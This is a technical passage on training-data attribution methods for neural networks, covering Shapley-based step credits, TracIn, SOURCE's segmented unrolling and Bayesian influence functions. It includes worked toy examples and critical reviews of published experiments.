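Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for players who earn a profit together. The utility $U(S)$ is what a group $S$ achieves, and the empty group achieves nothing. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which the total rises on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples, write $P_\pi(z)$ for the group of examples that come before $z$ in the order $\pi$. Then

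$$\phi_z(U) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[U\big(P_\pi(z)\cup\{z\}\big)-U\big(P_\pi(z)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all $N!$ orders of the examples.

The rule also gives credit to two documents that teach the same fact, even though removing either one alone doesn't change the query loss. If either document alone lowers the loss by 1 and both together also lower it by 1, each comes first in half of the orders and so receives a credit of ½.

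The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Null player:** an example that adds nothing to any group receives zero.
- **Symmetry:** two examples that add the same amount to every group receive equal values.
- **Linearity:** if a utility is a weighted sum of two others, an example's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all examples add up to $U(D)$.

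These axioms determine the division only after someone has chosen the utility. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, point out that applying the rule to data requires many such choices, often unrelated to the learning task. They argue that because the values are sensitive to these choices, the fairness the rule is meant to provide is under threat.

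### Retraining on every subset

Since 2019, $U(S)$ has usually been the performance of a model trained from scratch on $S$. An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional example. Approximations sample the subsets but still retrain many times. The result also depends on chance, because two runs on the same subset can yield different models. The version of the paper published in 2025 warns that this instability can violate the fairness axioms in practice.

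The calculation would have another problem even with unlimited computing power. It averages an example's contribution over models trained on many different subsets of the data, none of which is the deployed model. The deployed model came from one random initialization and one order of the data, and the average doesn't depend on either. Two models from the same training procedure therefore receive the same attribution, even if they behave differently on the query.

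Wang, Mittal and colleagues still recommend the retraining version of Data Shapley for questions about a learning procedure in general. It also works for algorithms that don't learn in steps, and it needs no changes to the training code.

### A utility for one step

Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, uses the batches and parameters of the actual run. At step $t$, take any subset $S$ of the batch $B_t$ and ask where the parameters would have gone if only the examples in $S$ had contributed to the update:

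$$\theta_{t+1}(S) = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{x\in S}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t).$$

The utility of $S$ at that step is the resulting drop in the query loss:

$$U_t(S) = \ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1}(S)).$$

Here, positive credit means that the example lowered the loss. The paper uses the opposite sign, defining utility as the loss change. The Shapley value $\phi_z(U_t)$ is the *step credit* of $z$ at step $t$. By the null-player axiom, an example outside the batch receives zero credit.

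The utility for the run is the sum $U(S) = \sum_t U_t(S\cap B_t)$. Linearity then gives

$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_z(U_t),$$

so an example's total is the sum of its credits at the steps that used it. By efficiency, the credits at one step add up to the actual drop $\ell(q;\theta_t)-\ell(q;\theta_{t+1})$. Summed over all steps, the intermediate losses cancel, and the credits of all examples add up to $\ell(q;\theta_0)-\ell(q;\theta_T)$, the whole reduction in the query loss.

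Every $U_t$ starts from the parameters $\theta_t$ of the full run, which depend on all the earlier data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues' interpretation of $U(S)$ as the cumulative loss change in a run that uses only the data in $S$ is therefore not quite right. In the three-step run of the previous section, the utility of $z$ alone is 0.375 for the first step plus 0.211 for the last, or 0.586. The query loss started at 0.5, and a squared loss can't fall below zero, so no training run could reduce it by that much. Training on $z$ alone would have lowered it by 0.469. $U(S)$ equals a real loss reduction when $S$ is the whole dataset, but not in general for smaller sets.

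### The first-order credit and TracIn

Even for one step, an exact Shapley value requires evaluating the query loss for every subset of the batch. For a small learning rate, a straight-line approximation of the query loss gives

$$U_t(S) \approx \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{x\in S}\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t).$$

Each example now adds the same amount whichever examples are already in the group. The average over all orders is that amount, so no enumeration is necessary:

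$$\phi_z(U_t) \approx \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

An example earns credit when the update that lowers its own loss also lowers the loss on the query.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, had reached this formula by another route and named their method TracIn. They began with training that uses one example per step. In that case, an example's influence is the exact drop in the query loss, summed over the steps that used it, and the influences of all examples add up to the total reduction. For larger batches, they saw no obvious way to divide the exact drop among the examples. They therefore approximated it to first order, which gives a sum with one term per example, and credited each example with its own term. Shapley's rule can divide the exact drop, and to first order it gives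 the same shares. Pruthi and colleagues use "TracInIdeal" for the exact drops, while Wang, Mittal and colleagues use it for the dot-product formula.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximation on a network with about 240,000 parameters trained on MNIST. Across 100 test images, the first-order estimate for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual loss change. They considered it impractical to trace every step of a long run, so their working method adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints. They also deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked the training images by influence on their own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half when the ranking used influence functions. The checkpoint version ignores the order of the data between checkpoints, which Pruthi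 and colleagues consider an advantage because a different run would have a different order.

### Sharing credit within a batch

The first-order credit of $z$ doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. A second-order approximation adds the curvature of the query loss. Write $a_x = \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)$ for the amount that $x$ contributes to the update, and $H_q$ for the Hessian of the query loss at $\theta_t$. Then

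$$U_t(S) \approx \sum_{x\in S}\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top a_x - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{x\in S}a_x\Big)^{\!\top} H_q\Big(\sum_{x\in S}a_x\Big).$$

Multiplying out the square gives one term $-\tfrac12 a_x^\top H_q a_x$ for each example and one term $-a_x^\top H_q a_y$ for each pair. An example's own term is part of its marginal contribution in every order. A pair's term appears when the second member of the pair arrives, and since each member comes second in half of the orders, each receives half of the term. The credit is therefore

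$$\phi_z(U_t) \approx \nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top a_z - \frac{1}{2}\,a_z^\top H_q\sum_{x\in B_t}a_x.$$

Suppose the first step of the three-step run had a batch of two, with the learning rate still 0.5. If the second item has zero gradient, $z$ moves the parameter by 0.25 and gets a credit of 0.219. If the second item is an exact copy of $z$, the batch moves the parameter by 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375, so each copy gets 0.188. Adding the second copy lowers the loss by less than adding the first, because the model is already closer to the target, and Shapley's rule averages the two reductions so that both copies get equal credit.

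This sharing happens only within a batch, because the sum in the formula runs over $B_t$. If the second copy comes at a later step, the first keeps its full credit and the second gets less, because its gradient is smaller by then. The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent this, since the two copies are not equivalent under a utility tied to particular steps. If data owners were paid according to these credits, two owners of the same text could receive different amounts because of a random shuffle.

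### One backward pass for a whole batch

A direct calculation needs a separate gradient for each example in the batch, and computing the gradients one by one is far slower than ordinary training. The *ghost dot-product* obtains the dot products without ever forming these gradients. As with data value embedding, it works with the two short vectors that make up an example's gradient in a linear layer, here called $a$ (from the layer's input) and $b$ (from its output). For two examples $i$ and $j$, the dot product of two such matrices reduces to a product of two numbers:

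$$\big(a_i b_i^\top\big)\cdot\big(a_j b_j^\top\big) = (a_i^\top a_j)\,(b_i^\top b_j).$$

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but the right-hand side needs only two dot products of length 1,000. For text, every token has its own $a$ and $b$, and the program sums such products over all pairs of tokens.

The procedure at each step goes as follows:

1. Add the query to the training batch and run one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. This pass produces $a$ and $b$ for every training example and for the query.
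2. In each layer, combine the query's $a$ and $b$ with those of each training example, and add the results over the layers.
3. Build the parameter update from the stored $a$ and $b$ of the training examples alone, so that the query doesn't affect the model.

The second-order credit needs one more backward pass. The vector $H_q\sum_x a_x$ is the same for every example in the batch, so the program computes it only once.

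### What a step credit leaves out

The table compares the step credits in the three-step run with the effects of removing each use. The second-order credits equal the exact ones because the loss is quadratic.

| Use | First-order credit | Exact step credit | Removal effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of $z$ | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| Use of $y$ | −0.125 | −0.156 | −0.039 |
| Last use of $z$ | 0.281 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
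| Sum | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.227 |

The query loss fell from 0.5 to 0.070, and the exact credits sum to this 0.430 drop. The first use of $z$ gets the largest credit but has only about a quarter of the removal effect of the last use. Its credit is large because it moved the parameter halfway to the target when the query loss was at its highest, and its removal effect is small because the two later steps shrank its effect on the parameter.

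A step credit measures the immediate change in the query loss, while a removal effect measures how much of a use's effect is left at the end of training. In a batch of one, the step credit equals the removal effect measured right after the step. For the first use of $z$, the removal effect is 0.375 after one step, 0.219 after two and 0.055 after three. For the last use, the step credit equals the final removal effect because no training follows. In larger batches the two can differ even at the last step, because removing $z$ removes all of its interactions with the other examples, while Shapley's rule credits $z$ with only half of each interaction.

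The first-order formulas for the step credit and the removal effect differ in two places. The step credit uses the query gradient at $\theta_t$, while the removal effect uses the one at the final parameters $\theta_T$. The removal effect also contains a product of factors $I-\eta H$, which carries the displacement through the later steps, and the step credit has the identity matrix in its place. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) writes TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley and the unrolled method of Bae and colleagues as versions of one formula, which differ mainly in how they weight each use of an example and how they carry its effect forward.

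So the size of an example's credit early in training is not evidence of whether the final model depends on that example. An example might teach the model something that lowers the query loss only after later data build on it, and the later examples would then receive the credit. The removal effects can't serve as shares of the loss reduction, because they don't add up to it. In the toy run they sum to 0.227, about half of the reduction. Rege classes both scores as attribution to a particular run whose data source stays fixed, but a step credit doesn't require the later data, since the measurement ends before they arrive.

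### GPT-2 on the Pile

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-small (124 million parameters), trained on the Pile without its copyrighted texts. Each batch held 16 texts of up to 1,024 tokens. With the ghost dot-product, computing first-order credits during training added almost no time. Computing second-order credits roughly doubled the training time. Both versions were more than 30 times as fast as computing every example's gradient separately.

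They measured the approximation error by drawing 20 random subsets of a batch and comparing the estimated loss change with the actual one for an SGD update on each subset. After they discarded a fifth of the values as outliers, the relative error was generally below 10% for the first-order formula and below 4% for the second-order one. The 2025 version reports a rank correlation above 0.94 for the first-order formula. These figures are for single SGD updates, but the model was trained with AdamW, so the figures don't measure how well the credits account for the run's actual loss reduction.

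In another test, they asked GPT-4 to rewrite a training text more and more freely, and used each version as the query. The table gives the average rank of the original among about 320,000 training texts. BM25 is a standard search formula that compares word frequencies.

| Query | First-order credit | Second-order credit | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
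| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a related topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917 |

Plain word matching was the best method for heavy paraphrases, which kept most of the names. The gradient-based scores had a clear advantage only for new texts on a related topic. The paper concludes from this last row that training data contribute to outputs that don't resemble them, and that the data's owners should therefore receive compensation. The evidence is thin for such a large claim. The averages cover only three original texts. A high rank also shows only that the original's gradient aligned with the query's when the model trained on it, not that the finished model would have done worse on the query without that text.

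Wang, Mittal and colleagues used in-run Data Shapley to clean training data. They trained a model for 20,000 steps and computed each text's credit for lowering the loss on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order credit. They removed these texts and trained a new model on the rest with the same settings. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

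Some of the removed texts were worthless, such as long stretches of blank space from the PubMed Central collection, meaningless numbers, and symbols left over from web crawling. Others looked normal, and the researchers suspect that these differed too much from the validation texts. The new model trained for only 10,000 steps, so the gain applies to the early part of training. Immediate credit also suits this task well because a model can learn little from blank text at any stage, so the text's effect at the end of training is unlikely to contradict its effect at the step. The experiment shows that the sign of the credit is useful for sorting large numbers of texts, but it doesn't test whether the credit for any single text is accurate. The same researchers also used the credits to track how the value of different text domains changes over a run.

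### Queries, optimizers and later steps

The query must exist before training starts because the program adds it to every batch. A query that comes up after training requires another run, whereas data value embedding can score new queries from stored vectors. Wang, Mittal and colleagues note that validation data are often available in advance, as with public benchmarks, and suggest approximating the credits from saved checkpoints when they aren't. But *DRIVE* (2026), a method for weighting examples during fine-tuning, assumes that no validation data are available during training, so it rules out these credits and uses a substitute that needs no query.

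Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the SGD formula to Adam in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They replaced the example's gradient in the credit with its Adam update, holding the running averages from earlier steps fixed. For single Adam steps, the new credits had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured loss changes, against 0.84 for the SGD formula. With the method, GPT-2 small trained at 95% of its normal speed. The paper's headline correlation of 0.11 for SGD-based scores is much lower, but it appears to compare scores from separate SGD and Adam runs, which would mix the formula's error with the difference between the two trained models. Because the method scores each step separately with the earlier averages fixed, its credits still omit a gradient's effect on later steps through those averages.

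In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026) criticize step credits for measuring only immediate effects. They work on federated learning, in which many participants train on their own private data and a server repeatedly averages their models. They give each example a "drop" term for its immediate effect, based on In-Run Data Shapley, and a "ripple" term for its effect on later rounds. The ripple term carries the displacement forward through a product of factors $I-\eta H$, as the unrolled formula does, and adds up the estimated effects on the query loss over a window of later rounds. In their experiments on small image models, the method took about twice as long as plain training, and a competing Shapley method took 62 times as long as theirs.

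Adding effects measured at successive times counts the same displacement more than once. With exact effects, the first use of $z$ in the three-step run would score 0.375 + 0.219 + 0.055 = 0.648, which is more than the query loss fell in the whole run. The scores of all three uses would total 0.664 instead of 0.430. Zeng and colleagues claim symmetry, linearity and the null-player property for their approximation, but not efficiency.

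Their approximation also discards the part of an early effect that is most likely to survive to the end of training. To save computation, it projects the displacement onto only the most strongly curved directions of the loss, but later steps leave a displacement in a flat direction almost unchanged. An example whose gradient lies outside the retained directions receives a ripple term of zero, which they present as an instance of the null-player property.

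## Training stages as the unit: segmented unrolling

Scoring every use of every example takes a lot of storage and computation. Scoring each example once per stage of training takes less of both, because a few saved checkpoints can then stand in for thousands of steps.

Stage scores also suit some questions better than step scores. Bae and colleagues (2024) describe the effect of removing an example on any single run as potentially "noisy and idiosyncratic", and an average over many possible batch orders is more stable. Developers also divide training into stages, for example when they pretrain a language model on one dataset and fine-tune it on another. Someone who wants to know whether a pretraining document still affects the fine-tuned model is asking about a stage rather than a step. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE (Segmented Stationary Unrolling for Counterfactual Estimation), estimates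 such effects.

### From steps to segments

The derivation starts from the unrolled estimate for one use and adds it up over every step at which training used the example $z$. Let $\delta_t$ be the number of times $z$ appears in batch $t$, $g_t$ its gradient at $\theta_t$, and $|B|$ the batch size, now the same at every step. If training draws its batches at random, removing $z$ shifts the final parameters on average by approximately

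$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_t}{|B|}\,\delta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,g_t\right].$$

Now cut the run into $L$ segments, where segment $k$ has $m_k$ steps. Let $S_k$ be the product of all the step matrices in segment $k$, and let $r_k$ be the shift that the uses of $z$ in segment $k$ have caused by the end of that segment. Later segments then multiply this shift by their own matrices, so the sum inside the brackets equals

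$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} S_L\cdots S_{k+1}\,r_k.$$

This only rearranges the terms. The approximation comes from treating each segment as stationary. The Hessian is assumed to have the same average $\bar H_k$ at every step of the segment, the gradient of $z$ is assumed to have the same average $\bar g_k$, and the mean learning rate $\bar\eta_k$ replaces the actual rates. Bae and colleagues also treat the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages. This neglects the correlation between real steps, which exists because the parameters change little from one step to the next.

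With these assumptions, the average of $S_k$ is

$$\bar S_k = (I-\bar\eta_k\bar H_k)^{m_k} \approx \exp(-\bar\eta_k m_k\bar H_k).$$

The matrix exponential applies the ordinary exponential function to each direction of curvature separately. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the segment multiplies a displacement by $e^{-\bar\eta_k m_k\lambda}$. In the earlier example, where each of 50 steps removed a tenth of the displacement, this factor is 0.0067, compared with 0.0052 for the exact product.

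For the segment's own contribution, suppose that the segment draws its batches from a dataset of $n_k$ examples. A batch then contains $z$ on average $|B|/n_k$ times, the batch size cancels, and the uses add up to a geometric series:

$$\bar r_k = \frac{\bar\eta_k}{n_k}\sum_{j=0}^{m_k-1}(I-\bar\eta_k\bar H_k)^j\,\bar g_k \approx \frac{1}{n_k}\big(I-\exp(-\bar\eta_k m_k\bar H_k)\big)\bar H_k^{-1}\,\bar g_k.$$

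Multiplying by the slope of the query loss gives the score:

$$\text{removal effect} \approx \nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{k+1}\,\bar r_k.$$

The term for each value of $k$ scores an example at one stage of training. If a model trains first on one dataset and then on another, the score of a document from the first dataset is $\nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top\bar S_2\bar r_1$. The calculation averages over all the places in the segment where the document could have appeared, so it doesn't require the steps at which training used the document, and it can't distinguish a use at the start of the segment from one at the end.

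### Between the influence function and the single step

Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the segment's own contribution multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta_k m_k\lambda})/\lambda$. In a strongly curved direction, this factor is close to $1/\lambda$, as in the inverse Hessian of the influence function. In a flat direction, it approaches $\bar\eta_k m_k$, the total learning rate of the segment, because later steps cancel none of the displacement.

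Bae and colleagues point out that $1/(\lambda+1/(\bar\eta_k m_k))$ behaves in much the same way. It agrees at both extremes and is at most 23% too small in between. The expression is the influence function's inverse Hessian with a small constant added to the curvature. Practitioners usually tune that constant by hand, but here the learning rate and segment length determine it.

If the whole run is one long segment and the model has converged, the exponential vanishes in every curved direction. The average gradient and Hessian are close to their values at the final parameters, and the formula reduces to the influence function. With one segment per step, the formula has the same step matrices as the unrolled estimate, but it still spreads $z$ evenly over all the steps instead of using its actual position. Using more segments therefore lets the score account for more of the order of training,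 but each segment needs its own gradient and curvature estimates.

### Two segments in one dimension

Suppose a one-parameter model trains for 50 steps with curvature 0.2, then 50 steps with curvature 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient of $z$ is 1 throughout. The table gives the two contributions to the parameter shift at several points in the second segment, omitting the factor $1/n$.

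| Steps into the second segment | Contribution of the first segment | Contribution of the second segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.161 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.163 | 0.632 |
| 25 | 0.259 | 0.918 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.993 |

The first segment's contribution starts at more than three times the second's peak, but less than 1% of it remains at the end. If the curvature had stayed at 0.2, 37% would have remained.

Reversing the order of the two segments raises the total shift from 1.01 to 3.53. The first segment now contributes 0.993, which falls only to 0.365 because the second segment is flat, and the second adds 3.161. A calculation with a single segment gives 1.66 for both orders because it uses the average curvature, 0.6.

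### Curvature from a few checkpoints

The Hessian of a network with millions of parameters is too large to write out, so SOURCE approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the derivatives with respect to its outputs. This gives the eigenvectors and eigenvalues explicitly, so SOURCE can compute the matrix exponential by exponentiating each eigenvalue. EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton form of the Hessian, so SOURCE, like data value embedding, can't detect an early effect that grows during later training.

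The averages $\bar H_k$ and $\bar g_k$ come from saved checkpoints. In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three equal segments, so each average comes from two checkpoints. Scoring the whole run takes about as much compute as one influence function calculation per checkpoint. A variant reduces this to one calculation per segment by averaging the parameters within each segment and computing the curvature once for each average. Both versions also require the run's learning rates and step counts, so someone with only the finished model can't use them.

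For Adam-type optimizers, Bae and colleagues assume that the rescaling of each coordinate stays fixed within a segment. Their formula therefore leaves out a training example's effect on Adam's running averages. Deng and colleagues later included this effect for single uses of an example.

### Results on finished, unfinished and two-stage runs

The models ranged from a network with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million. The tasks were regression, image classification, text classification with BERT (an older language model) and fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Bae and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with the linear datamodeling score, retraining on random halves of the data. The table gives scores for a small network trained on a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The last column uses ten training runs and, for most methods, averages their scores.

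| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, three segments | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |

HYDRA, a method from 2021, is the most useful comparison for choosing between steps and stages. It uses the parameters from every step and tracks exactly when training used each example, but it sets the Hessian to zero, so in its estimates later steps never shrink earlier effects. SOURCE with three segments scored almost three times as high. On this task, a rough account of how effects decay helped more than exact timing, though timing adds little to the score on a test that averages over batch orders.

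SOURCE had the highest score on every task for a single run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-9 image model for ten runs. All the methods became much less accurate when each retraining run left out one example. Bae and colleagues attribute this to the noise of retraining.

In another experiment, Bae and colleagues chose 100 test items that the models had classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful for each item, and retrained. Removing SOURCE's choices led to more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods, including on CIFAR-10.

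SOURCE's advantage was clearest for models that had not converged. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the targets in FashionMNIST and in a dataset for predicting concrete strength, and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions, which had outperformed TracIn on fully trained models, did worse than TracIn here, and SOURCE still performed best.

SOURCE was also tested on linear and logistic regression models trained for three epochs. These models have bowl-shaped losses, so the influence function should fail mainly because training stops early. SOURCE with a single segment was more accurate than the influence function, and the gap narrowed with more epochs. Since there was only one segment, the improvement came from accounting for the length of training, not from dividing the run into stages.

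Bae and colleagues tested stage scores directly in two experiments with sequential training. In one, they trained a network for 20 epochs on images of digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on images rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image model, for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 epochs on art paintings. The queries were test images from the second dataset, and they used the scores to predict the effect of removing examples from the first. SOURCE used two segments, with the boundary at the change of dataset, and kept only the first segment's term.

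SOURCE did better than the other methods in both cases. Its scores from a single run were typically more accurate than the competing methods' scores from ten. This is good evidence that a first-stage score can predict which effects remain after a second stage, though the competing methods were at a disadvantage. Influence functions and TRAK can't separate stages, so Bae and colleagues applied them to the two datasets combined. They didn't compare SOURCE with an unrolled method that follows every step. The two stages were also closely related, so neither experiment shows how well the scores work when fine-tuning teaches a very different task.

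### Better curvature estimates

EK-FAC makes several simplifying assumptions about the curvature. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these assumptions reduce accuracy. Its method, ASTRA, rewrites each segment's own contribution as an inverse Hessian with the added constant $1/(\bar\eta_k m_k)$. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution and refines it over 200 to 300 iterations per query and segment, using estimates of the Gauss-Newton matrix from small batches.

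The correction improved both influence functions and SOURCE in most settings. SOURCE used three segments throughout. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers. On that model, the score for influence functions averaged over several runs rose from about 0.25 to 0.6. So part of the error blamed on influence functions in earlier comparisons came from the curvature estimate.

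Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found evidence that a better estimate of a segment's own contribution $\bar r_k$ makes the scores more accurate, but no such evidence for the decay factor $\bar S_k$. ASTRA therefore keeps EK-FAC's estimate of the decay factor. This factor determines how much of an early stage's effect reaches the final model, so it is the main source of differences between early and late scores.

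They also found that restricting influence functions to strongly curved directions considerably lowered the linear datamodeling score on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Ripple Shapley keeps only such directions when it carries an early effect forward, so it may lose accuracy in the same way.

### Who draws the boundaries

The boundary between stages is obvious when a developer trains on one dataset after another, but in an ordinary run the researcher has to choose it. Bae and colleagues divided their runs into three equal stages. They suggest that a program could instead choose the boundaries by detecting changes in the Hessian or the gradients, but they leave this for future work.

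The two papers compare one segment with three, and three usually gave higher scores. Neither paper tries more than three segments or moves the boundaries within a run while keeping the number of segments fixed. For real networks, it is therefore unknown whether more segments would help or how much the scores depend on where the boundaries are.

In the two-segment calculation, the total shift is 1.01 when the boundary is at step 50, where the curvature changes. Placing the boundary 25 steps too late raises the total to 1.09, and placing it 25 steps too early raises it to 1.37. The scores of single stages can be proportionally further off than the total. With the boundary at step 75, the formula assigns 0.171 to the first segment, while using the actual curvature gives 0.097. The averaged curvature is too low for the last 25 steps of that segment, so the formula retains too much of the earlier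 contribution.

A sudden change in the example's gradient can cause a larger error. Suppose a segment lasts 50 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, and the gradient of $z$ is 1 for the first half and then drops to zero because the model has learned $z$. By the end of the segment, later steps have shrunk the contribution of $z$ to 0.075. SOURCE would use the average gradient, 0.5, and estimate 0.497, more than six times the true value. If the gradient were zero in the first half and 1 in the second, the true contribution would be 0.918, but the estimate would still be 0.497. Because SOURCE assumes gradients are stationary within a segment, its estimate ignores when in the segment the gradient was large, which a time-indexed score is supposed to capture.

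Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian and the gradients may change drastically while a large language model is being pretrained. They suggest using more segments, which takes more compute, but this helps only if there are enough checkpoints on both sides of the change. Neither paper tests SOURCE on pretraining or on a run with a known abrupt change. All the language-model experiments in both papers use already pretrained models.

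The tests on ordinary runs also check only the sum over all segments, which could be accurate even if the formula gave too much credit to the first third of a run and too little to the last. Neither paper reports removing an example from only the first third, retraining, and comparing the result with the first segment's term. So for a run on a single dataset, only the derivation supports dividing an example's effect into early, middle and late parts.

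## Influence measured at successive checkpoints

SOURCE splits an example's effect by when training used the example, and it measures every part at the end of the run. The effect can also be measured at other points in the run. In the three-step run, the effect of removing the first use of $z$ shrank with every later step.

A researcher can also ignore when training used an example and measure how sensitive the model at checkpoint $t$ is to that example's weight. This score exists for every example at every checkpoint. For instance, after the first step of the three-step run, the parameter is 0.5 and training has not yet used $y$. More weight on $y$ would pull the parameter towards 0, away from the query's target of 1, so $y$ already has a negative score.

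| Score | Time of use | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect of one use | step $s$ | end of the run |
| Step credit | step $s$ | right after step $s$ |
| SOURCE's term for one segment | segment $k$ | end of the run |
| Checkpoint score | none | checkpoint $t$ |

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) computed influence scores at checkpoints throughout training. They argue that the influence of one example on another can rise, fall and change sign as the model learns.

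### A covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

The ordinary influence function is a poor tool for this purpose, because a model in the middle of training is not at a minimum and its Hessian usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid both problems by replacing the single model with a cloud of parameter settings around it. The cloud is a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favours settings with a low loss on the data:

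$$p_t(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_x w_x\,\ell(x;\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2\Big).$$

Here $w_x$ is the weight of example $x$, normally 1, and $\gamma$ determines how tightly the cloud stays around the checkpoint $\theta_t$.

Raising $w_z$ a little makes settings with a high loss on $z$ less probable. If the query loss is also high at those settings, the average query loss falls, so $z$ helps. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to $w_z$ gives

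$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_z}\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(q)] = -\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(z)\,\ell(q)]+\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(z)]\,\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(q)] = -\mathrm{Cov}_t\big(\ell(z),\ell(q)\big).$$

The second term comes from the normalising constant, which also depends on $w_z$. If a positive score means a helpful example, the score is the covariance itself. Kreer and colleagues keep the minus sign and call the result the local Bayesian influence function.

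The cloud contains the information that the inverse Hessian would have supplied. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the settings spread out with a variance of about $1/(\lambda+\gamma)$, so they spread widely where the loss is flat and little where it is steep. If the cloud is a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint and both losses are nearly linear across it, the covariance becomes

$$\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),$$

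where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. This is the influence function with the usual small constant added to the Hessian.

The covariance also includes higher-order terms. Suppose the model fits both $z$ and the query perfectly, so that both gradients are zero. The influence function is then zero, but the covariance can be positive because a random displacement may raise both losses together. More weight on $z$ would narrow the cloud and lower the average query loss over it, but the query loss at the checkpoint itself could stay the same.

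Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by sampling:

1. Start a copy of the model at the checkpoint.
2. Take a small step against the gradient of a random training batch, add a pull back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise.
3. Compute and store the losses on all the candidate examples and queries at the new parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, usually from several independent starts, and compute the covariance between the stored losses.

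In practice, the sampler multiplies the average loss by a tunable constant, $n\beta$, rather than by the true number of examples. This constant and $\gamma$ determine the shape of the cloud, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose either.

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method's linear datamodeling scores were close to those of influence functions with EK-FAC, slightly higher on small sets of examples and slightly lower on large ones. The method did worse on language models. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, the method's best score after a wide search over sampler settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain products of gradients. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling around a language model.

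The method needs no curvature estimate in advance, and one set of samples gives the covariance between every pair of tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads). It was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models, with 400 text sequences and 18 queries, but five times slower on the small CIFAR-10 model. It therefore suits a study that scores a modest amount of text at many checkpoints.

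### Two phases and a change of sign

Lee and colleagues expect influence to change most when a model moves from one kind of solution to another. They take this idea from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In this theory, a region of parameter space around a good solution has a cost of approximately

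$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ the average loss of the solution and $\lambda$ its *learning coefficient*. The coefficient is low if many nearby settings work almost as well: halving the tolerated excess loss shrinks the volume of acceptable settings by a factor of about $2^\lambda$. The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest cost.

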